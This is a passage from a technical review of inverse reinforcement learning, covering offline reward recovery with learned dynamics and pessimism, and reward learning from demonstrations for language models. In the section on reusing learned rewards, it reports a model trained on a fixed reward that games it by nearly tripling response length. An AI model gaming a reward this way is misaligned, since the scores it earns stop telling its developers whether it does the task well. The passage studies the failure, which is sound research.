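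The two calculations are compatible. If each bad episode contains one disagreement, then ε is p/T, and 2εT² equals 2pT. The quadratic bound holds the error per step fixed as episodes get longer, while the linear bound holds the number of demonstrations fixed, so the learner gets more examples as episodes get longer. The linear bound also becomes quadratic if the learner needs a separate policy for every time step, because log M is then proportional to T. Interaction alone doesn't prevent quadratic growth, since MMDP and NRMM interact with the environment and still have a worst case proportional to T².

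The linear bound needs a suitable list of policies, plenty of demonstrations and an environment that stays the same. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, a thousand demonstrations give p below 2 per cent, but 25 give 67 per cent, which guarantees little.

In practice, cloning can do much better than that. Swamy and colleagues note that a simple cloned policy matches the expert on their walking and running tasks with 25 demonstrations. They made those tasks harder by replacing some of the learner's actions with random ones, but left the demonstrations unchanged. Wu and colleagues did the same on half-cheetah, with a 1 per cent chance of a random action at each step. Cloning reached 78 per cent of the expert's performance, compared with 100 per cent for IRL with SAC and 107 per cent for the pessimistic version.

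These tests show that interaction helps, but not that a cloned policy's own errors compound. The random actions push the learner into states the expert never had to handle, and matching the expert on every demonstration does not teach the learner what to do there. Interaction helps by supplying data from those states.

The evidence from undisturbed tasks is mixed. In a small ant maze, Wu and colleagues' pessimistic method reached 97 per cent of the expert's performance and cloning reached 74 per cent. IRL with SAC reached only 21 per cent, so unguided interaction did much worse there than cloning, which uses no interaction. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, cloning from a single demonstration failed on most MuJoCo tasks. However, cloning scored only 760 on ant in those experiments, compared with 1632 in Chen and colleagues' runs, and the ValueDICE comparison showed that a poor implementation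 of cloning can account for a large gap.

Interaction lets a learner account for its own weaknesses, an advantage that more expert data cannot replace. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a path three lanes wide, where the agent earns a reward in the top two lanes and the expert always stays in the middle. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a lane, and its later policies go straight. Cloning copies the expert and goes straight on the first step, so a slip leaves the agent in the bottom lane, where it earns no reward for the rest of the episode. A learner that tries out its own later policies finds that it should move up first, so that the same slip leaves it in the middle lane.

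## 2023 to 2025: Fixed logs, learned dynamics and pessimism

Most methods that shortened the inner loop still let the learner act. If a candidate reward made a bad action look attractive, the learner tried it, and the next reward update took the result into account. When the learner has only a fixed log, a candidate reward can favour an action whose consequences were never recorded, and nothing in the data will correct the error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the risk of online learning to exploration and the risk of offline learning to extrapolations that the learner cannot check.

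Suppose a log contains only drivers who stay on the road. A network trained on this log to predict the car's motion has no examples of driving on grass, and it may predict that the car keeps its speed there. If the reward is for progress, the policy will then cut the corner across the grass. A realistic simulator would show the car getting stuck in the mud, but the learned model will keep predicting that it gets through. A stronger optimiser will only exploit more of these errors.

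In IRL, such an error damages the reward as well as the policy, whereas in ordinary offline reinforcement learning the reward is given and only the policy suffers. The outer loop in IRL has to find a reward that fits the behavior of an expert who never cuts the corner. The expert is avoiding the mud, but if the model predicts that the shortcut is worth 5 more than the road, the reward has to include a penalty of at least 5 for taking it. An agent with this reward would avoid a paved shortcut too. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, call this kind of failure reward extrapolation error.

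### From early deep methods to pessimism

Two earlier methods brought neural networks to IRL from fixed logs. Deep successor feature networks (2019) estimate feature expectations from a log, which Klein and colleagues had done with least squares, but still need a reward linear in known features. Approximate variational reward imitation learning, or AVRIL (2021), drops that restriction and learns a policy together with an approximate distribution over rewards. Yue and colleagues argue that methods of this generation used the reward mainly as a step towards a policy and did little to address extrapolation. In their tests with 10,000 expert transitions, AVRIL scored 184 on hopper, compared with 3,603 for the expert data.

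Researchers in offline reinforcement learning had meanwhile turned to pessimism. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simple version, MOReL (2020), which learns several dynamics models and detects state-action pairs that the log does not cover. Any simulated trajectory that reaches such a pair goes to a halt state with a large negative reward. In the driving example, the shortcut would end as soon as the car left the road. Other algorithms, described in *A Tutorial* (2025), subtract a penalty that grows with uncertainty or replace each Q-value with the lowest value in a region around the estimate.

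### Offline maximum-likelihood IRL

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, carry the single-loop method ML-IRL over to fixed logs. They still choose the reward parameters θ to maximise L(θ), the discounted log-likelihood of the demonstrations under a policy π_θ. That policy is now soft-optimal for the reward r_θ(s,a) + U(s,a) in a learned dynamics model P̂. The penalty U is negative, and it is largest where the model is least certain. The algorithm, Offline ML-IRL, has four steps:

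1. Train several neural networks on the logged transitions. Each predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state.
2. Set U(s,a) from the networks' uncertainty, for example to minus the largest spread that any of them predicts.
3. Improve the policy in the learned model under r_θ + U. In the experiments, this means 20 simulated episodes of MOPO, an offline algorithm that uses such penalties.
4. Update θ as ML-IRL does, using one demonstration and one trajectory simulated in the learned model.

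Steps 3 and 4 then repeat, with the model and the penalty fixed.

The demonstrations come from the real dynamics P, while the policy is optimal in P̂. The softmax policy gives

log π_θ(a|s) = r_θ(s,a) + U(s,a) + γ E_P̂[V(s')] − V(s).

If P̂ were correct, the values would cancel along the expert's trajectories except at the start, which would leave

L̂(θ) = E_E[Σ γ^t (r_θ + U)] − E[V(s₀)].

The algorithm maximises L̂ instead of L. The gap between L and L̂ is at most

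γC/(1 − γ) · E_E[‖P − P̂‖₁],

where C bounds the size of the soft value and ‖P − P̂‖₁ adds up the errors in the predicted probabilities. The average is over the expert's visits, so the model has to be accurate only where the expert goes. That makes data collection much easier than covering every state and action.

For finite state and action spaces, Zeng and colleagues prove that the best reward under L̂ comes within ε of the best possible likelihood if the number of logged transitions is at least proportional to

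γ²C² · N_sa · N_s / ((1 − γ)²ε²),

leaving out a logarithm. N_sa and N_s count the state-action pairs and the states that the expert visits, and the log must cover each of those pairs about equally well. C can itself grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 can multiply the requirement by more than 10,000.

ML-IRL's convergence guarantees also hold for L̂, but only to within a margin that depends on the error in the Q-values. Kang says the method bounds the squared error of the reward, but none of the theorems bounds that error, and the shaping ambiguity remains.

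Zeng and colleagues use the likelihood result to guarantee that the recovered policy is close to the expert's. This step assumes that the expert's policy equals π_θ for some θ, which means that the expert is optimal in the learned model with the penalty included. A real expert has never seen the log and has no reason to avoid actions that the log has little data on.

### The log matters more than the demonstrations

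The experiments used D4RL, a public collection of logged data from simulated robots, with the rewards hidden. The "medium" log holds a million transitions from a partly trained policy. "Medium-replay" holds everything a learner recorded while training up to a set level, and "medium-expert" includes a million transitions from an expert-level policy. The table shows average returns over six seeds with 5,000 expert transitions (five trajectories). Cloning and ValueDICE used only the demonstrations.

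| Task | Cloning | ValueDICE | Offline ML-IRL, medium | Offline ML-IRL, medium-replay | Offline ML-IRL, medium-expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2801 | 3073 | 2453 | 3046 | 3347 | 3512 |
| Half-cheetah | 4472 | 1125 | 7641 | 9237 | 11231 | 12175 |
| Walker | 2329 | 3191 | 3989 | 3995 | 4201 | 5384 |

The large gains on half-cheetah depend almost entirely on the log. Going from one demonstration to ten with the medium log raised the score only from 7690 to 7706, while switching to the medium-expert log with a single demonstration raised it to 10,812. The medium-replay log includes the learner's early, clumsy behaviour, but it also beat the medium log on hopper and half-cheetah, probably because that behaviour is more varied.

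The Hopper results are less favourable to Offline ML-IRL. With ten demonstrations, ValueDICE scored 3443 and cloning 3237, while Offline ML-IRL scored 2461 with the medium log and 3351 with the medium-expert log. A learned model can therefore hurt performance when the demonstrations are already enough for imitation.

### CLARE: pessimism inside the reward

Offline ML-IRL adds its penalty to the reward from outside. CLARE, which stands for conservative model-based reward learning, trains the reward itself to be pessimistic. It combines expert data with "diverse" data of lower quality and gives every recorded pair a weight β(s,a). The reward minimises

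Z E_π[r] − E_E[r] − E_D[β r] + Z ψ(r),

where E_π averages over the policy's visits in the learned model, E_D averages over all the data, ψ keeps the reward small, and Z is 1 plus the average weight. Training goes as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of dynamics models on all the data.
2. Compute the weights from the models' uncertainty.
3. Improve the policy with SAC in the learned model under the current reward.
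4. Take a few gradient steps on the reward, lowering it where the simulated policy goes and raising it on expert pairs and on pairs with positive weights.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat. With every weight at zero, CLARE reduces to maximum entropy IRL in a learned model.

The weights come from a bound on the policy's shortfall. Suppose that true rewards lie between −1 and 1, and measure returns as discounted averages per step. Yue and colleagues prove that

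J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ E_π[c(s,a)] + 2 TV(policy, demonstrations) + 2 TV(demonstrations, expert).

TV is the total variation distance between visit distributions, which is the share of visits that would have to move to make the two distributions equal. The cost c(s,a) is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the model's error for the state-action pair (s,a), measured in total variation. The last term depends only on the demonstrations, so the algorithm can reduce only the other terms.

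Moving a share m of the visits from an expert pair to the best-modelled pairs lowers the c term by m times the difference in c and raises the distance term by 2m. The move is therefore worthwhile when the expert pair's c exceeds the minimum by more than 2. With γ = 0.99, the factor 2γ/(1 − γ) is 198, so the rule moves visits away from an expert pair if the model's error there is more than about one percentage point above the minimum.

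An analyst can't measure the true model error, so the practical version of CLARE uses the spread that the networks predict and treats a pair as uncertain if its spread exceeds a threshold u. It removes uncertain expert pairs from the target and divides their weight equally among all pairs below the threshold, expert or not. Suppose there are 100 expert pairs and 900 diverse ones, and that 80 of the expert pairs and 420 of the diverse pairs are below the threshold. The other 20 expert pairs lose their 20 per cent of the weight to these 500 pairs, so about 17 per cent of the behaviour that CLARE imitates comes from the diverse data, regardless of its quality.

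The theory requires finite states and actions as well as the true model error, and it guarantees a return rather than a correct reward. CLARE and Offline ML-IRL both use the predicted spread in place of the true error, but it is an imperfect substitute. It measures how random a network predicts the outcome to be, and a network can predict a small spread around the wrong outcome for states that were not in its training data.

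### What the extra data contributed

Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on much smaller datasets. The middle columns show its average return with 5,000 expert transitions alone, with 5,000 random or medium transitions added, and with 10,000 expert transitions.

| Task | Expert only, 5,000 | With random data | With medium data | Expert only, 10,000 | Medium data's own score | Expert data's own score |
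|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2858 | 2974 | 3613 | 4991 | 3496 | 5010 |
| Hopper | 1886 | 1892 | 2135 | 2605 | 1423 | 3603 |
| Ant | 1978 | 1960 | 3879 | 3940 | 3969 | 5173 |
| Half-cheetah | 1714 | 1114 | 4889 | 4975 | 4668 | 10749 |

Medium data helped on every task, while random data made little difference on three tasks and hurt on half-cheetah. But on all tasks except hopper, CLARE's score with medium data was within 5 per cent of the medium data's own score, so the method may have learned largely to behave like the medium policy. In another test on half-cheetah with 50,000 medium transitions, CLARE scored 4,754 with 2,000 expert transitions and needed 50,000 expert transitions to reach 10,930.

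CLARE beat the other offline methods on almost every dataset, but the comparison favored it in two ways. The researchers chose u separately for each experiment based on the score it produced. On walker with random data, scores for the three settings ranged from 1083 to 2990, and someone with only a log could not have known which setting to pick. The cloning baseline was also weak, scoring 242 on half-cheetah with 10,000 expert transitions, while Zeng and colleagues got 4936 from cloning with the same number.

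In their own comparison, Zeng and colleagues found that CLARE did well on hopper but scored only 437 to 841 on half-cheetah with 5,000 expert transitions. They attribute this to CLARE matching the visits in all the data, so that a large low-quality log outweighs a few demonstrations. The weights partly support this explanation, because with a million logged transitions nearly all the redistributed weight goes to non-expert pairs. The comparison also trained the dynamics model on the log alone, without the expert data that CLARE normally includes, which may have made expert pairs look more uncertain. But a policy that faithfully copied the medium data should score over 4,000, so a poor dynamics model or unsuitable settings probably also contributed.

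### Does pessimism distort the reward?

Wu and colleagues preferred a pessimistic Q-function to a pessimistic reward because it saves exploration, but a fixed log rules out exploration anyway.

Yue and colleagues put COMBO, a conservative offline algorithm, into the inner loop of maximum entropy IRL and left the reward update unchanged. With 10,000 expert transitions, this combination scored below 50 on all four tasks. The failure suggests that the reward itself must be pessimistic, but doesn't establish it, because Offline ML-IRL works with the same general design.

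Leaving the penalty outside the reward does not keep its influence out. Perfect knowledge of the expert's policy determines the sum r_θ + U up to shaping. If the true reward is r and the dynamics model is correct, a perfect fit therefore gives, up to shaping,

r_θ = r − U.

Since U is negative, the recovered reward is too high wherever the log is thin.

In the two-state world, a soft-optimal expert spends only about 6 per cent of its steps staying in A. Suppose this rarity gives staying in A a penalty of 2, while the other actions have no penalty and moving is an anchor action with a known reward of 0. To match the expert, the recovered reward minus the penalty must be 0 for staying in A and 1 for staying in B, so the recovered rewards are 2 and 1 respectively. With the penalty, the learner behaves exactly like the expert. If someone later trains a new agent on this reward in a simulator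 without the penalty, staying in A is worth 20 and staying in B is worth 10, so the agent will settle in A and earn no true reward.

Zeng and colleagues reused a recovered reward by learning it with the medium-expert log, labelling the medium-replay log with it, and training a new policy on the labelled data. The results were similar to those from running IRL directly on the medium-replay log. But they trained the new policy with MOPO, which applies its own penalty, so the test does not show how well the reward would work without one.

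CLARE distorts the reward in the opposite direction. In the example with 100 expert pairs, CLARE never raises the reward of the 20 uncertain ones, and lowers it whenever the simulated policy visits them. A surgeon's rare but essential manoeuvre could get a negative reward because the model predicts its outcome poorly. When Yue and colleagues trained a new policy in the real environment on CLARE's reward, it learned more stably than a policy trained on the true reward. They attribute this to the penalty on risk. The penalty is useful for control, but it makes the reward depend on the limits of the data as well as the expert's preferences.

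### The nested loop and the dynamics model

Kang regards Offline ML-IRL as a neural version of the Hotz–Miller approach, with conservatism as its one substantial addition. Both methods need estimated transition probabilities, but Offline ML-IRL also returns to a nested optimisation. Kang adds that estimating the dynamics in high dimensions is still as hard as before, and that conservatism could be added to almost any other estimator.

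The nested loop is the smaller of the two problems. Each policy update runs in a learned model, so it requires computation but no interaction with the environment, and neither method trains the policy to convergence before changing the reward. CLARE needed 5 to 10 rounds and finished within an hour on a workstation.

The difficulty of learning the dynamics is harder to dismiss. The sample guarantee depends on the number of states and does not cover networks that predict continuous ones. The half-cheetah scores suggest that the model was already the main limit on performance in a benchmark whose states are joint positions and velocities, and camera images would be much harder to predict. Small errors also accumulate over a simulated trajectory. CLARE limits this by starting each simulation from a recorded state and stopping after five steps, but the states visited in these short simulations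 only roughly approximate where the policy would go over a full episode.

### BiCQL-ML: no dynamics model and no policy

*BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) uses neither a dynamics model nor an explicit policy. It alternates between updating a Q-function and updating a reward network, from recorded transitions only.

1. With the reward fixed, update Q to reduce the squared error in the soft Bellman equation plus a conservative penalty, α E_D[V(s) − Q(s,a)]. The penalty comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL). It lowers Q-values in general and raises those of recorded actions.
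2. With Q fixed, update the reward.

The second step was meant to maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions under the softmax of Q, which is

E_E[log π_Q(a|s)] = E_E[Q(s,a) − V(s)].

The reward parameters do not appear in this expression. A reward affects behaviour only through the Q-function computed from it, so if Q is held fixed, the gradient with respect to the reward is zero. In the two-state world, raising the reward for staying in B from 0.5 to 1 raises the expert's probability of staying there from 69 to 84 per cent if the Q-values are recomputed, but leaves it at 69 per cent if they are not. ML-IRL gets a useful gradient because it accounts for how the solved Q-function changes with the reward.

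Park points out the problem and substitutes a regression, which moves r_θ(s,a) towards

Q(s,a) − γV(s').

This is the implicit reward that IQ-Learn uses, and substituting it changes what the algorithm optimises. Without the conservative penalty, an exact first step would find the Q-function for the current reward, and an exact second step would turn that Q-function back into the same reward. Any starting reward would then be a solution, including one unrelated to the expert's behaviour.

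The penalty makes the algorithm learn from behaviour. V(s) − Q(s,a) equals −log π_Q(a|s), so minimising its average maximises the likelihood of the logged actions. If training reaches a point where the reward and Q agree exactly, the Bellman error is zero and the penalty must be at a minimum on its own. The softmax of Q is then a behaviour-cloning policy, and the learned reward is one of many, differing by shaping, that explain that policy. This maximum-likelihood component is in the Q-function step and covers every action in the log, so if the log mixes expert and weaker behaviour, the Q-function learns to imitate the mixture.

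The convergence proof does not cover this algorithm. The proof assumes that the reward step returns the unique likelihood maximiser for the current Q, but when Q is fixed, every reward gives the same likelihood. It also assumes that one full round brings any two candidate rewards closer together, but without the penalty, an exact round leaves them unchanged.

Park tested the rewards by training a new policy on each with SAC in the simulator. With one demonstration, these policies did better than cloning, ValueDICE and an online adversarial method on three of four MuJoCo tasks, while ValueDICE was slightly ahead on half-cheetah. With ten demonstrations, ValueDICE also came close on hopper. Park reports the results only as learning curves and does not compare them with CLARE or Offline ML-IRL. Unlike cloning, the new policies were trained by interacting with the environment, which may explain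 part of their lead. Because the environment did not change, a shaped reward could also do as well on this test as the true one.

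## 2024 to 2026: Demonstrations for language models

The main weakness of the offline robot methods was the dynamics model, which they had to learn from a limited log. Text generation avoids this problem because the effect of adding a word to a text is known exactly. It also has far more demonstrations than any robot task, since every worked solution or edited abstract records its author's choices.

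### Text as a decision process

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to give the next state. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train a model on demonstrations, raises the probability of each demonstrated token, so it is behaviour cloning.

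Several earlier difficulties disappear in this setting. An offline learner doesn't need a dynamics model or a penalty for where that model might be wrong. Transitions are deterministic, so one observed next state gives the exact average over next states, which removes the sampling bias in ValueDICE and in IQ-Learn's squared penalty. The soft value V is a sum over the vocabulary, so it doesn't need the separate policy network that continuous actions require.

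The size of the action space is still a problem. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens, and any set of demonstrations contains almost none of them. Generation is also slow because the model produces one token at a time, and this slows every method that compares demonstrations with the learner's own text. The shaping ambiguity also remains.

### Fine-tuning with a temporal-difference penalty

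Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted IQ-Learn to text. A language model already computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax of these scores gives the probabilities. If the logits serve as Q-values, IQ-Learn's offline objective becomes a loss to minimise over the demonstrations:

E_E[−log π(a|s) + λ(log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s'))²].

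The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second squares the implicit reward Q(s,a) − γV(s') and is called a temporal-difference regulariser because it links the values of successive states. Setting λ to 0 gives plain fine-tuning.

The regulariser depends on the overall level of the logits at each prefix, which does not affect the fine-tuning loss. Suppose that V is 5 at one prefix and 4 at the next, that the demonstrated token has probability 0.5, and that γ = 1. The implicit reward is log 0.5 + 5 − 4, or about 0.3. Adding 3 to every logit at the next prefix leaves all the probabilities, and therefore the fine-tuning loss, unchanged, but it lowers this reward to about −2.7, which the regulariser penalises more.

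It also pulls the implicit reward towards zero. A soft-optimal agent with no reward would maximise the entropy of its texts, which may explain why the method's clearest benefit was more varied output.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on news summaries and school mathematics problems. They also tested a small PaLM 2 model on mathematics, summaries of online posts and English-to-German translation. The method gave small gains in task performance over fine-tuning and larger gains in diversity. It also resisted overfitting on small subsets of the news data, where fine-tuning got worse as training continued. GAIL was harder to use because it needed a fine-tuned T5 model as its starting point and was very difficult to stabilise on PaLM 2.

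The extra computation is modest if the model doesn't have to generate text during training. The table gives milliseconds per training batch.

| Operation | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning update | 189 | 422 | 1031 |
| IQ-Learn update | 196 | 606 | 1355 |
| GAIL update | 451 | 1064 | 1410 |
| Generating a batch of text | 443 | 1345 | 1823 |

On the largest model, offline IQ-Learn takes about a third more computation than fine-tuning, and the online version takes about three times as much as fine-tuning. The actual overhead is smaller than these figures suggest, because the comparison used smaller batches for fine-tuning.

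Online data improved diversity but hardly changed accuracy on the mathematics problems. On robot tasks, the learner learns from such data to recover from mistakes, but a language model can only add tokens, so it can never return to an earlier prefix.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) argues for IRL on the grounds that cloning's loss can grow with the square of the text's length. Foster and colleagues' linear bound for log loss, which fine-tuning minimises, weakens that argument. Wulfmeier and colleagues found larger gains from IRL with longer texts and with fewer demonstrations, which fits a moderate version of the argument.

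### Learning to reason from answers alone

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train them to do this with a program that checks final answers and rewards correct ones. Essays and research plans have no such checker, but good examples of them exist. These examples rarely include the author's reasoning, so fine-tuning a model to maximize the probability of the answer would require summing over every line of reasoning that could have led to it.

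Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, avoid this sum by learning a reward r(q,a) for a question q and a complete answer a. The policy maximises the reward minus β times its KL divergence from a fixed reference model. Its best distribution over answers is then

π(a|q) ∝ π_ref(a|q) exp(r(q,a)/β),

and the gradient of the likelihood is the familiar difference between the expert's reward gradient and the policy's, divided by β. The policy can reason however it likes, because the reward depends only on the answer.

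RARO uses one language model as both policy and critic. The critic reads an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question and must identify the expert's. If it is right, it earns a reward of 1; otherwise, the policy earns 1. An earlier version judged answers one at a time, but as the policy improved, the critic's verdicts became little better than random and training became unstable. RARO therefore compares answers in pairs and also lets the critic declare a tie, which earns each side partial credit. If a tie earns the critic 0.55, declaring one is better than guessing unless the critic has more than a 55 per cent chance of being right. The critic also trains on old policy answers so that it can still detect the mistakes in them.

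The tasks were Countdown, in which the model combines four numbers to make 24; DeepMath, a broad set of mathematics problems; and poetry. GPT-5 judged the model's poems against poems by experts. The table shows accuracy for Countdown and DeepMath and win rate for poetry, all in per cent.

| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | RARO | Training with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
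| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

RARO nearly matched the checker on Countdown, where a critic can verify an answer with simple arithmetic. It fell about nine points short of it on DeepMath, where checking an answer often means solving the problem. Removing the replayed answers cut accuracy on the smaller DeepMath model from 41.3 to 35.4 per cent, and removing the critic's reasoning cut it to 35.9.

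In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) used a critic as the policy's only source of reward. The critic is a separate model that reads one question and one answer, and the reward is its estimate of the probability that the answer is a reference answer. Making the critic larger than the policy closed the remaining gap on three simpler tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers, a programming version of Countdown, and converting a text code for a molecule into its chemical formula.

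| Task | Fine-tuning | Smaller judge | Larger judge | Training with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.005 | 0.861 (0.6 billion) | 0.949 (4 billion) | 0.938 |
| Countdown in code | 0.449 | 0.718 (1.7 billion) | 0.878 (32 billion) | 0.858 |
| Chemical formula | 0.945 | 0.773 (8 billion) | 0.816 (32 billion) | 0.679 |

On the first two tasks, the larger judge's lead over the checker is within the margin of error, and the judge-trained models also had more training steps. Fine-tuning scored close to zero on multiplication, probably because the references contained only the product, so the model learned to state it without writing out the steps. Fine-tuning outperformed the other methods by a wide margin on chemical formulas, where written reasoning seems to matter less.

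As the policy improved at multiplication, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50 per cent, as GAIL's theory predicts. The judge's scores still tracked the size of the remaining errors, so it was useful for training at that stage. This doesn't show whether the judge could train a new model from scratch.

### Rewards for single steps

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) used demonstrations that include the reasoning and trained a classifier to score individual tokens. Its method, R-AIRL, counts a policy's reasoning as good if it reaches the same answer as the expert and bad if it doesn't. It also creates bad examples by inserting errors into expert reasoning. On problems with one correct answer, this comparison with the expert's answer is close to using a checker. The classifier also lacks the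 special form of AIRL's classifier, so AIRL's theorem about recovering the reward doesn't apply.

R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, counting the best of three reward densities for each. Rewarding only the last token usually worked best. On the school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.8 per cent with a last-token reward, 70.1 per cent with fine-tuning and 38.4 per cent with a reward on every token.

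Two more studies learn rewards for intermediate steps. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trains the reward to separate the expert from all past policies, which guards against forgetting. It also writes the reward in terms of Q to avoid an extra outer loop. *rePIRL* (2026) is designed to learn step rewards without access to an expert's policy or reward function.

### Can anyone reuse these rewards?

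The easiest way to test whether a learned reward can be reused is to generate several answers and use the reward to select one. Cai and colleagues used the critic to judge a knockout tournament among 16 answers, which raised DeepMath accuracy from 41.3 to 53.6 per cent for the smallest model. Fanconi and colleagues found that choosing the highest-reward answer of 16 beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. They also applied rewards trained with other models, and often on other datasets, to answers from a fine-tuned Qwen model. All 18 combinations improved accuracy, by 1.9 to 13 percentage points, so the rewards captured something about correct reasoning that isn't specific to one policy.

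Training a policy against a fixed reward is a harder test than selection. Selection only considers candidates from an ordinary model, while training lets the policy search for answers that no ordinary model would write. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) ran this harder test in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, using a reward simple enough to inspect. The reward depends on eight features of a response, including its length, its topics, and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A logistic classifier learns which combinations of these features distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's responses.

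A 3-billion-parameter model was first fine-tuned on 4,000 demonstrations, then trained further on the learned reward. An AI judge compared each version's responses with the original model's.

| Training after fine-tuning | Win rate, all eight features | Win rate, length left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | – |
| Fixed reward | 58.1% | 83.7% |
| Reward refitted during training | 85.8% | 84.6% |

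With the fixed reward, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier had learned to score longer responses as more expert, and it had no examples showing where that stopped being true. By the end, it scored a random policy response above a random demonstration about 92 per cent of the time. This is the pattern a coverage failure produces in a retraining test. The result also counts against the claim in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that modelling the expert's reward lets a learner make goal-directed decisions in unseen states.

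Refitting solved the problem by lowering the reward for length once the policy began to exploit it, but it also tied the reward to a particular training run. Leaving length out made the fixed reward almost as good as the refitted one. However, the researchers knew to remove it only because they had named the features and could read their weights, which they could not do with a neural judge that has billions of parameters.

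The fixed reward came from the start of training, so this experiment doesn't test the final, refitted reward. None of these studies trains a new model from scratch on its final reward in its main experiments. The retraining test in IR³ is still the closest result.

### Why a tree of prefixes hides the reward

Text meets AIRL's condition that transitions be deterministic, but it fails another of AIRL's conditions. The argument below is an inference from the definitions in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which does not discuss text.

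AIRL's recovery theorem requires all states to be linked through shared predecessors. In text, each prefix has only one predecessor, which is the same text without its last token. "The cat sat" and "The cat ran" are linked because both follow "The cat", but neither is linked to "A dog barked". Prefixes are linked only if they differ in just their last token, so the states form isolated groups.

In the courier example, two isolated groups gave AIRL one spare constant. Here there is a spare constant for every prefix that has a continuation, so a learner can imitate the writers perfectly while its recovered reward is zero everywhere. AIRL's score is g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), and at the exact saddle point it equals log π*(a|s). Suppose that γ = 1 and that writers begin their reply to a prompt with "Yes" 80 per cent of the time, and continue with "because" in half of those cases. If h is 0 at the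 prompt, log 0.8 = −0.22 after "Yes", and −0.22 + log 0.5 = −0.92 after "Yes because", then the score equals log π*(a|s) at each step with g = 0. The same construction works for any text, with h equal to the log-probability of everything written so far.

All texts end with the same stop token. If this token always leads to a single end state, that state is a sibling of every continuation and links all the groups. But recovery then depends on how often people stop at each prefix, even in the middle of a phrase, where the probability is almost zero and impossible to estimate well. AIRL's state-only reward would also have to be the same for stopping at a prefix as for continuing from it, so it couldn't reward the quality of the finished text.

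Without discounting, a soft-optimal writer produces each text with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The frequencies of complete texts in the demonstrations therefore determine their total rewards, up to one constant per prompt, but not how each total divides among the tokens. Methods that score whole answers do not need this division. Learning step-level rewards requires other evidence, which R-AIRL gets from its inserted errors and answer comparisons.

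### What the reward reveals about the writers

Even a reward for whole answers depends on the reference model. If experts give answers X and Y equally often but the reference model gives X 90 per cent of the time, the reward for Y must exceed the reward for X by β log 9 for the trained model to match the experts. A second model trained on this reward, with a reference that already gives each answer half the time, will choose Y 90 per cent of the time, even though the experts did not favour Y. This happens because the reward reflects the difference between the experts and the first reference model.

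The soft-optimal model also assumes that writers prefer the choices they make often, even when those choices come from habit or a house style. When many people wrote the demonstrations, the reward describes their combined choices and may not fit any one of them. In some studies, the writers were language models. GPT-5.1 wrote the main demonstrations for Wiliński and colleagues, and language models generated the reasoning in two of the three datasets that Fanconi and colleagues used.

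A high reward is good evidence only that an answer is more typical of the demonstrations than of what the learner was producing, in ways the judge can detect. On tasks with one right answer, typical answers and correct answers are nearly the same, which is why these methods do so well there.

Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for research grants from the title alone, using a 235-billion-parameter model as the judge. Biomedical researchers who saw a real and a generated abstract side by side mistook the real one for the generated one 55 per cent of the time, up from 44 per cent before training. After training, the generated abstracts were more coherent and based their hypotheses on preliminary findings, which the model had invented, since it had only the title. The real abstracts described work the scientists had done or planned to do, but a judge that sees only the title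 and abstract can't reward an abstract for describing real work or plans.

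## 2025 to 2026: Recovering rewards by staged regression

With text, one recorded step is enough to compute the implicit reward, Q(s,a) − γV(s'). But a patient can respond to the same drug in several ways, so computing the reward requires the average of V(s') over the possible next states. Offline ML-IRL and CLARE got this average from a learned dynamics model, which had to predict every part of the next state. Because the average is a single number, an ordinary regression can estimate it from the log, with states and actions as inputs and V(s') as the target. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 use regressions like this to recover a reward without a dynamics model or an inner reinforcement learning loop.

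### GLADIUS: one Q-function, two losses

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, returned to the two facts behind the Hotz–Miller inversion and anchor actions. Choice frequencies fix the differences between the Q-values in a state, and the soft Bellman equation at the anchor action fixes their level. Economists had solved the two equations one after the other, usually over a table of states. GLADIUS, the method of Kang and colleagues, combines them in one loss for a Q-network:

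E_E[−log π_Q(a|s)] + E_E[1{a = a_s} (r(s,a_s) + γ E[V(s')] − Q(s,a_s))²].

The first term is the behaviour cloning loss. The second is the squared soft Bellman error of Q, computed only on transitions where the expert took the anchor action a_s.

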